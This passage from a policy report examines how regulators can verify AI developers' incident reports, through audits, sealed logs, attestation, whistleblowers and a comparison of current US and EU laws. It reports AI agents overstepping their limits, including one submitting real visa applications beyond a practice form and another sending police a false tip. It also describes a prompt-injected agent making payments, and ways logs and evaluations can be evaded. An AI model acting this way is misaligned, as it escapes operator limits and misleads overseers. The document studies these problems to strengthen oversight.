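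All four registers could have missed some deaths, and pairing the inspectorate's list with one of the compensation registers gave a figure of 265. If the lower figure is right, the inspectorate had recorded 70% of the deaths. A legal duty to report left many deaths unreported even in a rich country with good records, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a similar duty would bring in nearly every AI incident. Police records have been less complete in some poorer countries. *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa* estimated twice as many victims of road crashes in Bamako as the police had reported and four times as many as health facilities had. In Malawi, the estimates in *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* imply that police recorded under 40% of road deaths.

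The method depends heavily on the assumption that being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose there were 200 incidents, half of them conspicuous and half quiet. The developer finds 80 of the conspicuous ones and the outside source finds 50, with 40 in common, but neither finds any of the quiet ones. The three counts are the same as before, so the formula still gives a total of 100 and a capture rate of 80%, when the true rate is 40%.

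This kind of dependence makes a developer look better than it is, and it is probably the usual kind for AI, because an incident that makes the news is likely to reach both the developer and any outside list. If a developer added incidents to its report after reading about them in the press, and the regulator used press reports as the second source, the developer would appear to have a nearly perfect capture rate. The regulator should therefore prefer an outside source that the developer doesn't see before filing its report.

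Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If people complain either to the company or to an ombudsman but seldom to both, the overlap shrinks. With 100 real incidents and an overlap of 30 instead of 40, the formula gives 133, which makes the developer look worse than it is. Failing to recognise ten of the 40 matches would have the same effect.

With three sources, analysts can use statistical models that allow for overlap between any two of them. *A three source capture–recapture study of fatal injuries in Iran* used this approach and estimated that the main register missed about 13% of deaths. However, no model can account for incidents hidden from all the sources.

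A regulator that publishes such an estimate should state the counts behind it. In January 2026 the journal *PLOS One* retracted a capture–recapture study of road deaths and injuries in Ethiopia. According to the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the journal's advisers couldn't reproduce the estimates from the study's counts. They could check this only because the study had published the counts.

### Sampling the developer's own records

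The next step is to ask for some of the underlying records. An auditor picks reported incidents at random and compares each entry with the logs and complaints behind it. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of meeting at least one wrong entry among 300 is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The rule of three applies here too, so if the auditor finds no errors in 300 entries, the error rate is probably below 1%. The check can catch a wrong severity grade, a wrong version number, a duplicate or an invented entry. The auditor has to choose the sample, because a developer could pick the files with the fewest errors.

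The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every error, which may be optimistic for records of AI agents' work. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one subtle change to each of 115 such records, then asked AI models and people whether anyone had tampered with the records they were shown. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the untouched ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, spotted fewer changes than either model, flagging 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones.

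An auditor who notices half of the errors needs to check about 600 records for the same 95% chance. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the auditor would also have to investigate about 30 correct records. Most mistakes in a developer's files would probably be less subtle than these alterations, so an auditor may need fewer records in practice.

A sample of submitted reports can't reveal omissions, however large it is. Suppose a system had 100 serious incidents and the developer filed accurate reports on 60. An auditor could check all 60 against the logs and find no mistake. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrow two terms from accounting. Occurrence means that the recorded events happened, and completeness means that every event is in the record. An auditor can test occurrence by looking for evidence of each reported event, but testing completeness has to start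 with evidence from outside the report and check whether the report includes those events.

A random sample of everything the system did will rarely include a serious incident. If 24 of 40 million tasks caused one, a sample of 300 tasks has less than a one in 5,000 chance of including any of the 24. It is more productive to sample files where an unreported incident would probably leave a trace, such as refunds, restored backups, alerts that staff dismissed and complaints that they closed as minor.

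Suppose staff closed 2,000 complaints as minor, and an auditor rereads 300 of them and finds six that describe serious incidents. That 2% rate suggests about 40 serious incidents among the 2,000 (95% interval: about 18 to 86). If the developer had reported 24 incidents, it missed at least these six and probably more than 24. This check still misses incidents that nobody complained about, and it fails if the developer deletes complaints about serious incidents before the auditor arrives.

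### Third-party audits

NRC inspectors could check a nuclear site's indicators in about 30 hours a year, but an AI regulator may not have enough staff who understand developers' logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent private auditors do this kind of work under public oversight. The audits would cover a company's safety and security as a whole, not just its reported figures. The paper defines four assurance levels, which indicate how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusions.

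| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, selected documents, the company's written statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, records of earlier incidents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and long-running concealment |
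| 3, high | Several years | All model internals, detailed logs, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company, several separate audit teams, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

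Brundage and colleagues say the costs are very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought auditors could already work at level 1 and might reach level 2 by mid-year, but levels 3 and 4 would take until 2027 at the earliest. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

For reported figures, the step from level 1 to level 2 matters most. A level 1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them, so an incident count in a level 1 report is little more reliable than the company's own claim. A level 2 auditor sees records of earlier incidents and samples of logs, and can ask support staff how they decide which complaints to pass on. Audits at both levels are better at finding mistakes than fraud. An audit that only checked a data summary wouldn't need access to the model's internals or months of testing,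 so it would probably cost less than the table suggests.

An audit can also confirm that a figure is accurate but overlook systems the figure doesn't cover. A company usually runs many versions of its models, some for individual customers and some for its own staff. Auditors who confirm the incident count for the public chatbot may never hear about a customised version with weaker safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look across the whole company. A data summary could serve the same purpose by listing every system it covers and every system it leaves out.

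Auditors need to be independent as well as competent. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard showed what can happen when an auditor depends on a few large clients. Few companies develop frontier AI, so their auditors could easily become just as dependent. Brundage and colleagues propose limits on staff moving between auditors and developers and, at level 3, having someone other than the developer pay the auditor.

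### What the auditor needs to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need secrecy too, although most discussion of audits concerns the developer's secrets. They call it a mutual privacy problem when each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. A developer wants to protect its weights and design, while an evaluator wants to protect its test questions, because a developer that saw them could train the model to answer them.

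They compare this with Volkswagen, whose engineers knew the details of the emissions test and so could write software that recognised it. An AI developer wouldn't need software that sophisticated, because it generally knows when an evaluation is taking place and usually runs the model on its own servers, whereas Volkswagen's cars were in other people's possession.

Their argument is about testing models, but it also applies to records. A developer that knows an auditor will examine March's refunds can tidy up those records first. Bucknall and colleagues complain that many technical proposals protect only the developer. In two schemes based on zero-knowledge proofs, for example, the developer would see the entire audit.

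One suggested remedy is a trusted intermediary, a neutral body that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This needs no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to believe the intermediary was unbiased.

Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to keeping evaluation methods secret. The first is that people can't judge the quality of an evaluation without knowing its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could vet evaluators, and that evaluators could be more open about less sensitive tests. The second is that developers know their own models best and could help evaluators do better work, as Anthropic said after an early outside audit of one of its models. The researchers accept this but would rather give the evaluator more information about the model, even if the evaluator then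 spends time rediscovering things the developer already knew.

The conflict is easier to resolve when the auditor is checking figures. The auditor can publish its entire method except for which records it will pick, and it needs to keep that secret only until the developer has put its records in a form it can't alter.

### Sealing the logs

A cryptographic hash lets a developer commit to its records without handing them over. The hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same one. The developer sends the regulator the fingerprint of each day's log. When the auditor later asks for 300 records, the developer has to produce the original ones, because altered records wouldn't match the fingerprint.

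The auditor can check one record without seeing the whole log. The developer can combine the fingerprints of individual records in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint remains. To show that a record belongs to the log, the developer supplies only the other fingerprints needed to compute the final one from that record's. *Right to History* (2026) cites research in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

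Someone other than the developer has to hold the final fingerprint. Otherwise, the developer could rewrite the log and calculate a new fingerprint. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a similar point about Amazon's cloud service, which seals its customers' activity logs. The seal is useful only to people who trust Amazon, so it doesn't help in a dispute with Amazon.

Sealing catches later edits and deletions, but not records that were false or missing from the start. Dai and colleagues tested this with a hash chain, in which each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it. In 14 runs, they made an agent's software leave one of the model's replies out of its log, and in another 14 they made it insert a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

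Omissions can also be accidental. SWE-agent, a widely used program that lets a model work on software, accepts one action at a time. When a model proposed several at once, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked actions for this or a similar reason, and nothing in those logs showed that anything was missing.

Dai and colleagues found that comparing an agent's logs with a second record worked much better than reading the logs closely. They kept this record outside the agent's software, and it covered everything that passed between the software and the model. On runs for which they had fixed all their rules in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On another set, which covered more kinds of software, it detected 109 of 115 alterations.

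Of the work published in 2026, this study seems to come closest to demonstrating a completeness check on usage logs. It used 14 programming tasks in a laboratory, and the researchers kept the second record themselves. In commercial use, a customer or a cloud host would have to keep it, since two records under one developer's control could both be wrong. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined produced a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

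Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If the records available to an auditor would be the same whether an agent followed the rules all month or broke them once without recording it, no method of reading those records can justify the conclusion that the agent followed the rules. The auditor can refute the developer's claim with one authenticated violation, but supporting it requires independent records in which any violation would have appeared.

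A discrepancy doesn't always mean the developer's log is wrong. In a teaching example from Zhao and colleagues, a company's mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log shows three. The agent may have bypassed its log, or a person may have sent the fourth email from the same account.

Chatbot logs are also difficult to verify because conversations can branch and change when users edit earlier messages or ask for new answers. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifiable chat transcripts, therefore checks that each change is of a permitted kind instead of forbidding all changes. It also avoids public logs, since conversations are private.

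### Proving that the calculation is correct

A developer may still miscount what is in its logs after sealing them. Letting an auditor repeat the count would expose users' conversations, but two techniques could avoid this.

One method uses secure hardware. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area with encrypted memory, which even the machine's owner can't normally inspect. The chip then signs an attestation, a record of which program ran, on which data, and with what result. A regulator could approve a counting program, the developer could run it on the logs, and only the signed total would leave the sealed area.

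Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for safety tests rather than usage logs. An auditor and a developer load encrypted test questions and an encrypted model into the sealed area, and neither sees the other's material. This addresses much of the mutual privacy problem. They ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 through three tests of 500 questions each:

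| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed area of an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, same number of cores, unsealed | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor, unsealed | $0.12 | 202 |

The prototype cost about 48 times as much as a graphics processor, mostly because its secure hardware couldn't use one. (The paper's text gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the unsealed ordinary processor.) Sealing alone roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times.

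These costs matter less for data summaries because adding up log entries takes far less computing than running a language model. They do matter if a model has to read and classify the conversations inside the sealed area. At the prototype's rate, processing a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $58,000, compared with $1,200 on a graphics processor. A large developer could afford the $58,000 once a quarter.

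Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Running the same count on several makers' hardware would let each party choose which attestation to believe, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the data.

The other technique relies on mathematics instead of a chip maker. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) explains that a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about a computation is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that one of two balls is red and the other green, without telling him which is which. He hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. She then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being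 right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

In the same way, a developer could prove that applying a stated counting rule to the log with a given fingerprint yields 24 incidents in 40 million tasks. The regulator would see the fingerprint, the rule, the result and the proof, but none of the conversations.

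Recent work has focused on proving which model answered a request. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the company running a model publishes a fingerprint of it and stores about one kilobyte of data for each token the model produces. An auditor sends questions as an ordinary customer, then identifies itself and demands proof that the stated model wrote the answers. The company can't prepare special answers because it doesn't know which customers are auditors. The system could help confirm the version field in a summary.

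*FlashProve-Next* (2026) is a design for proving commercial models' replies without revealing the model or its hidden instructions. The design's target is that an honest service fails to produce a proof for at most one reply in about a million. At that rate, nearly 1,000 of every billion replies could lack a proof, so a regulator couldn't treat every missing proof as evidence of cheating.

Its specification calls this target "completeness", a standard term in cryptography that could easily mislead a regulator. It means that an honest party can nearly always produce a proof, not that the log contains every event. If a system had 24 serious incidents and the developer left 20 out before sealing the log, the developer could still produce a valid proof that the log contains four, and an attestation from secure hardware would confirm that number.

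Proofs are also harder to use when a check depends on human judgement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines checks that depend on something outside the computation, and cites known limits on how short and easy to check proofs about them can be. For example, whether a chatbot's medical advice was dangerous may depend on doctors' opinions. The developer can record those opinions in the log and prove that it counted them correctly, but the proof won't show that the doctors were right or that the developer chose impartial ones.

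### Whistleblowers and penalties

If a developer keeps an incident out of every record, its own staff are the people most likely to know about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on treaties that limit large-scale computing, separates checking what somebody has declared from finding what they haven't. The paper, which hadn't yet gone through formal peer review, finds that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need much less preparation than most technical methods, many of which nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested.

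It is unclear how well whistleblowing works, because it depends on how many people know about the concealment and how loyal they are. If 20 people know about a concealed incident and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If only three know, the chance is 14%. A regulator can increase the number of people who know by requiring the support, engineering and legal teams each to sign the incident count. Brundage and colleagues would add protected reporting channels and, at the highest levels of assurance, rewards. A disgruntled employee may be mistaken or lying, so a tip should lead to a search of the records and not directly to a fine.

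Baker and colleagues also suggest having data centres declare their large users and comparing the actual computing with the uses a developer has declared. This could reveal a system that the developer left out of its summary. It wouldn't reveal a serious incident that staff had graded as minor, because the computing is the same however the incident is graded.

None of these checks will deter a developer that loses nothing when caught. If hiding an incident saves a company $5 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, a fine must exceed $50 million to make hiding it unprofitable on average. If outside records and whistleblowers raise that chance to 50%, a fine of just over $10 million is enough. Better detection therefore allows smaller penalties, which a court may be more willing to impose.

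The rules also need to cover missing evidence. Under the scheme Zhao and colleagues propose, an auditor usually has to call a claim undecidable if the required records are gone. If that verdict has no consequences for the developer, a company with a damaging log has an incentive to lose it. Zhao and colleagues would therefore report a lost log as a failing in its own right. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, and would provide a process for settling disputes. A developer that finds and corrects its own omission should face a much smaller penalty than one whose omission the regulator discovers, because otherwise developers have little reason to look for omissions.

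## What current AI laws require developers to report

A regulator can punish a developer for leaving out an incident only if the law required the developer to report it. Most AI laws now in force or about to take effect require developers to report individual serious incidents and provide written assessments of their own risks. They seldom require developers to report how much their systems are used, which is needed to calculate an incident rate.

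A case from 2026 can be used to compare what the laws cover. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said the episode hadn't compromised its systems. Anthropic told the government in October.

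### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, these developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- A loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly one that could kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage.
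- Unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury.
- Deception by a model that subverts its developer's controls, except in a test designed to provoke it.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

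The visa applications probably fall outside this list, since nobody was harmed and Hoefer doesn't suggest that the model deceived Anthropic. Many ordinary harms fall outside it too. For example, a chatbot encouraging one user's suicide would not be a loss of control in the usual sense or a catastrophe on the law's scale.

According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, an incident report needs only four pieces of information: the date, why the incident counts as critical, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to report how much the model was used, which version it was, or how the developer found the incident.

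Large developers, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The summaries give regulators some information about systems that a company uses only in-house, which regulators can't otherwise see. But an assessment is a judgement about what might happen, so a developer could file these summaries without stating how many tasks its internal agents performed or how many went wrong.

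Large developers must also publish a safety framework. The bill requires them to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but according to the California State Assembly's analysis, it doesn't prescribe particular standards for the public disclosures. Two companies could therefore comply fully and still publish documents that can't be compared.

The public will see very little of what the state receives. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from California's public-records law. The office may share reports with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety.

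From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce a yearly report of anonymised, combined incident information. If the report lists six incidents and five companies were covered, readers won't know whether each company had about one or one company had all six. This would still be better than the hidden reports about surgical staplers, because the public would learn that confidential reports exist and roughly how many there are.

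### How California would find a missing report

Only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). That is far below the $50 million needed to deter the company in the earlier example, which had a 10% chance of being caught. At those odds, a single violation of SB 53 would cost it at most $100,000 on average in fines. Lawsuits and bad publicity might deter it more than the fine.

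The duty to report incidents covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote names only large ones. A smaller developer that hid an incident would apparently break the law without facing that fine.

SB 53 is stronger on whistleblowing. Kodama and Chen explain that California employees are protected from retaliation if they tell a government agency that they reasonably believe their employer has broken the law. Failing to report a critical incident breaks the law, so any employee who told an agency about such a failure would be protected. Staff who assess or manage risk are also protected when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

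The public can also report incidents through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. In principle, the state could match these reports against developers' and estimate how many incidents neither group found. Critical incidents are probably too rare for this estimate to be very useful, but one confirmed public report with no matching developer report would be enough to start an investigation.

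### California's count of crisis referrals

Another California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which are designed to hold human-like conversations that can meet a user's social needs. From 1 July 2027, each operator must report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The report must also describe the operator's procedures for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and it can't contain personal information. The office must publish the data on its website, so outsiders will see more of it than of anything filed under SB 53.

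The law doesn't require operators to report how many users or conversations they had. Two operators could each report 60,000 referrals when one has 2 million users and the other has 60 million, so the first made 30 referrals per 1,000 users and the second made one. Even if operators reported their user numbers, it would be hard to tell which chatbot was safer. The first might attract more people in distress, or it might show a helpline number whenever someone mentions feeling tired. A single user could also account for dozens of referrals.

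More importantly, the published count covers only the referrals a chatbot made, and harm is more likely to come from conversations where it should have made one but didn't. If 100,000 conversations in a year call for a referral and the chatbot correctly makes 60,000, it misses 40,000. If a software change then reduces correct referrals to 30,000, the published count halves while missed referrals rise to 70,000. An operator could present the lower count as a sign of happier users. Checking a sample of conversations without a referral would reveal the missed ones, as it would for OpenAI's flagged shares, but SB 243 doesn't require this.

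### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, except that developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days and must write more detailed frameworks.

The shorter deadline should help officials respond to ongoing incidents. It does little to help them test a safety claim, because the report still lacks exposure data (how much the system was used). It may also make the first report less accurate, since a company can rarely determine the cause of an agent's behaviour in three days. A state analyst counting incidents by severity or cause would need to wait for corrections.

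Either deadline also starts only once the developer knows about the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can report an incident long after it happened and still comply. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. If the law had covered this event, a report in early October would have met California's deadline, although the event was over two months old.

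### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

The provider of a high-risk system must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after sale. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a company to gather the data needed for a summary. But the provider keeps the data, and authorities see it only if they ask. The provider must also report each serious incident, without being asked, to the national authority where it happened. The deadline is usually 15 days, but it is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

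These duties have produced little data so far. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

The rules for general-purpose models already apply. They set safety duties for models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of a Code of Practice that spells out how to comply. Kodama and Chen give its deadlines for reporting to the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission:

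| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Someone's death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to property, the environment, people's health or their fundamental rights | 15 days |

This list includes many ordinary harms that California's leaves out. A single user's suicide could qualify if the model's replies contributed to it. The visa applications probably wouldn't qualify, because they caused no serious harm and the department's systems remained intact.

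A developer must also report the chain of events, the root cause, any patterns it has noticed in monitoring the model after release, and the actions it has taken or recommends. The patterns might include an incident rate, but the developer decides which ones to describe. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, which provides the corrections that a summary needs.

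The Commission's best tool for testing claims is its power to request additional documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. A request could cover the number of conversations, the capture rate or any other missing field, provided the Commission explains why it needs the information. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a provider that refuses or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover.

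Companies that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, must show by other means that they comply. The Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, warn that these companies may receive more requests because the AI Office will know less about them.

The public would not normally see developers' answers to regulators. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information, and to request only strictly necessary data. Even if the AI Office had the exposure figures it needed to refute a developer's claim, outside researchers might be unable to repeat the calculation.

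### What the US task force has asked for

The US federal government has told developers to report incidents, but the legal basis is unclear. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force issued a statement on incident reporting on 9 October 2026, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the task force called disclosure a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The statement named no penalties or means of enforcement.

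Later events make it hard to treat the statement as binding law. On 15 October the task force adopted its charter and put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of building a reporting system. The meeting included no discussion of new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Two days later, the task force's head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as an example of why it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, which suggests that reporting was not already mandatory.

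The task force was still working on the details in November. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. Shorouk News, an Egyptian newspaper relaying Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report them. That was a change from October, when the task force warned of unspecified consequences for companies that failed to report.

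A reasonable argument for the softer approach is that companies facing less liability may write better reports. As Hoefer points out, a candid report may set out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to know. But the government would gain too little from limiting liability if the limit also covered companies that stayed silent. The protection could apply only to incidents that a company reports promptly and fully.

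Under a voluntary accord with the White House, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have also agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These steps might improve the companies' own records, but neither involves sending the government incident counts or usage figures.

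### A federal definition of an incident

The most detailed federal text so far is voluntary guidance that three agencies, including the standards institute NIST, published on 16 October. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, its main definition is of a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. The guidance defines a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Developers can share both kinds of event with the agencies.

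The visa applications appear to fit this definition, as Hoefer says, because the operator had confined the model to a practice form. Nobody was hurt, but the definition doesn't require harm. The guidance therefore covers early signs of trouble that SB 53 leaves out. Hoefer notes that it also calls for tamper-resistant logs and an analysis of each incident's cause.

However, the definition excludes actions that an attacker caused. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions to pay $50,000 to a stranger, and an office agent obeys them. The guidance treats the payment as instructed, so it isn't primarily a control incident. A company could truthfully report no control incidents in a quarter when its customers lost millions of dollars this way. The distinction makes sense for engineers because the two problems need different remedies, but a regulator testing a claim about customers' losses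 would have to count both.

The guidance is also aimed mainly at training and testing, although companies can apply it to systems in public use. Reports from testing can show an agent's capabilities, but they aren't a sample of what happens to customers.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July, would turn much of California's approach into federal law. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. Large developers would also have to send summaries of their internal-use assessments every three months, on much the same terms as in California.

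Unlike California's law, the bill counts any loss of control over a model and any unauthorised access to its weights as incidents, even if nobody is hurt. The visa applications might therefore count, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control". One company might report every agent that strayed outside its test environment, while another might report only agents that its staff couldn't shut down. The more careful company would then appear to have more incidents.

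An incident report would have to contain the date, a description, the reason the incident is critical, and whether it involved internal use. It would again have no field for exposure, but the under secretary could add one by regulation, which would be a simple way to get the missing figures without another act of Congress.

The bill does much more than SB 53 to check developers' claims. Each year, a large developer would have to hire an independent auditor to examine whether it follows its own framework. The auditor would have access to the records, staff and systems it needs, though the developer could forbid copying or insist that the auditor work on its premises. The developer would pay the auditor, but the payment couldn't depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

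Very large developers would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months. The organisation would have to disclose any limits on its access, and the under secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce its findings. This could reveal that a developer had given the reviewer only its most favourable records.

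The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million, as in California, but each day a violation continues would count as a separate violation. A developer that hid an incident for 50 days could owe $50 million, the amount at which hiding it stopped being profitable in the earlier example.

The under secretary would have to restrict incident reports to staff who need them, but state attorneys general could choose to receive copies. The verification organisations' reports would be exempt from the federal freedom-of-information law, though developers would have to publish redacted versions and explain the redactions. From 2028, Congress would receive a yearly report with anonymised totals.

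### What regulators will receive

| Regime | What developers send | To whom and when | Who else may see it | Exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical incidents, summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services; 15 days, and every three months | Other officials; the public gets yearly anonymised totals from 2027 | No |
| California SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals, procedures | Office of Suicide Prevention; yearly from July 2027 | Anyone, on the office's website | No |
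| New York RAISE Act | Critical incidents | The state; 72 hours, from January 2027 | Broadly as in California | No |
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities; 2 to 15 days, once the rules apply | Other authorities, under Article 78 | Only on request |
| EU, general-purpose models | Serious incidents, with causes and updates | AI Office; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Other authorities, under Article 78 | Only on request |
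| US task force | Security incidents | Reporting system still in preparation | Not settled | None announced |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Critical incidents, summaries of internal-use risk assessments, audit reports | Commerce Department; 72 hours, every three months, and yearly or half-yearly for audits | State attorneys general who opt in; the public gets redacted audits and yearly totals | Not unless a regulation adds it |

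These reports are least useful for checking claims about how often a system causes harm, because that also requires knowing how many conversations took place. Suppose a developer claims fewer than one death per billion conversations, and the AI Office receives three reports of deaths in a quarter. If there were 300 million conversations that quarter, a system exactly at the claimed limit would have three or more deaths only about 0.4% of the time, so the reports would be strong evidence against the claim. If there were 30 billion, three deaths would be well within the limit. The AI Office could demand the number of conversations, but California's officials would probably have to work from whatever the company had published about its usage.

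The same difficulty applies to numerical limits in general. Regulators also can't verify claims about safeguards, because no regime requires developers to report incidents with the safeguard on and off. A rise in crisis referrals after an operator installs a new detector shows that the detector responds more often, but not that fewer people come to harm.

Incident reports are much better at refuting claims that something can't happen. If a developer says its model can't give meaningful help with a cyberattack, one confirmed report of such help refutes the claim, however much the model has been used. Reports of deceptive behaviour, a category in both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, could likewise refute a claim that a model has never worked against its developer. An absence of reports would support neither claim, and a developer is unlikely to report its model's deception if the deception succeeds.

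A regulator could test a claim that the next version will be safer by comparing incidents before and after its release, if the incident descriptions happened to name the version. It would also need to know how much each version was used.

A developer's claim that it follows its own safety framework is easier to test. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, but California receives no audit of whether they do. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor could check the incident files for serious events that staff had graded as minor to avoid reporting them.

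## Confidentiality arrangements and their effect on verification

The public will see little of what developers send regulators under these laws. How much this weakens outside checks on safety claims depends on which details stay secret and who else may see them. Tesla's robotaxi crashes are a useful test case because NHTSA held a description of each crash for months before the public could read any of them. We can therefore compare what outsiders could work out before and after the descriptions became public.

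### Tesla's crash narratives

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists three parts of a crash report that a company can ask the agency to keep confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative, which is the company's own description of the crash. After removing personal details, NHTSA publishes the rest, including the car's model, the month, the type of road and what the car hit.

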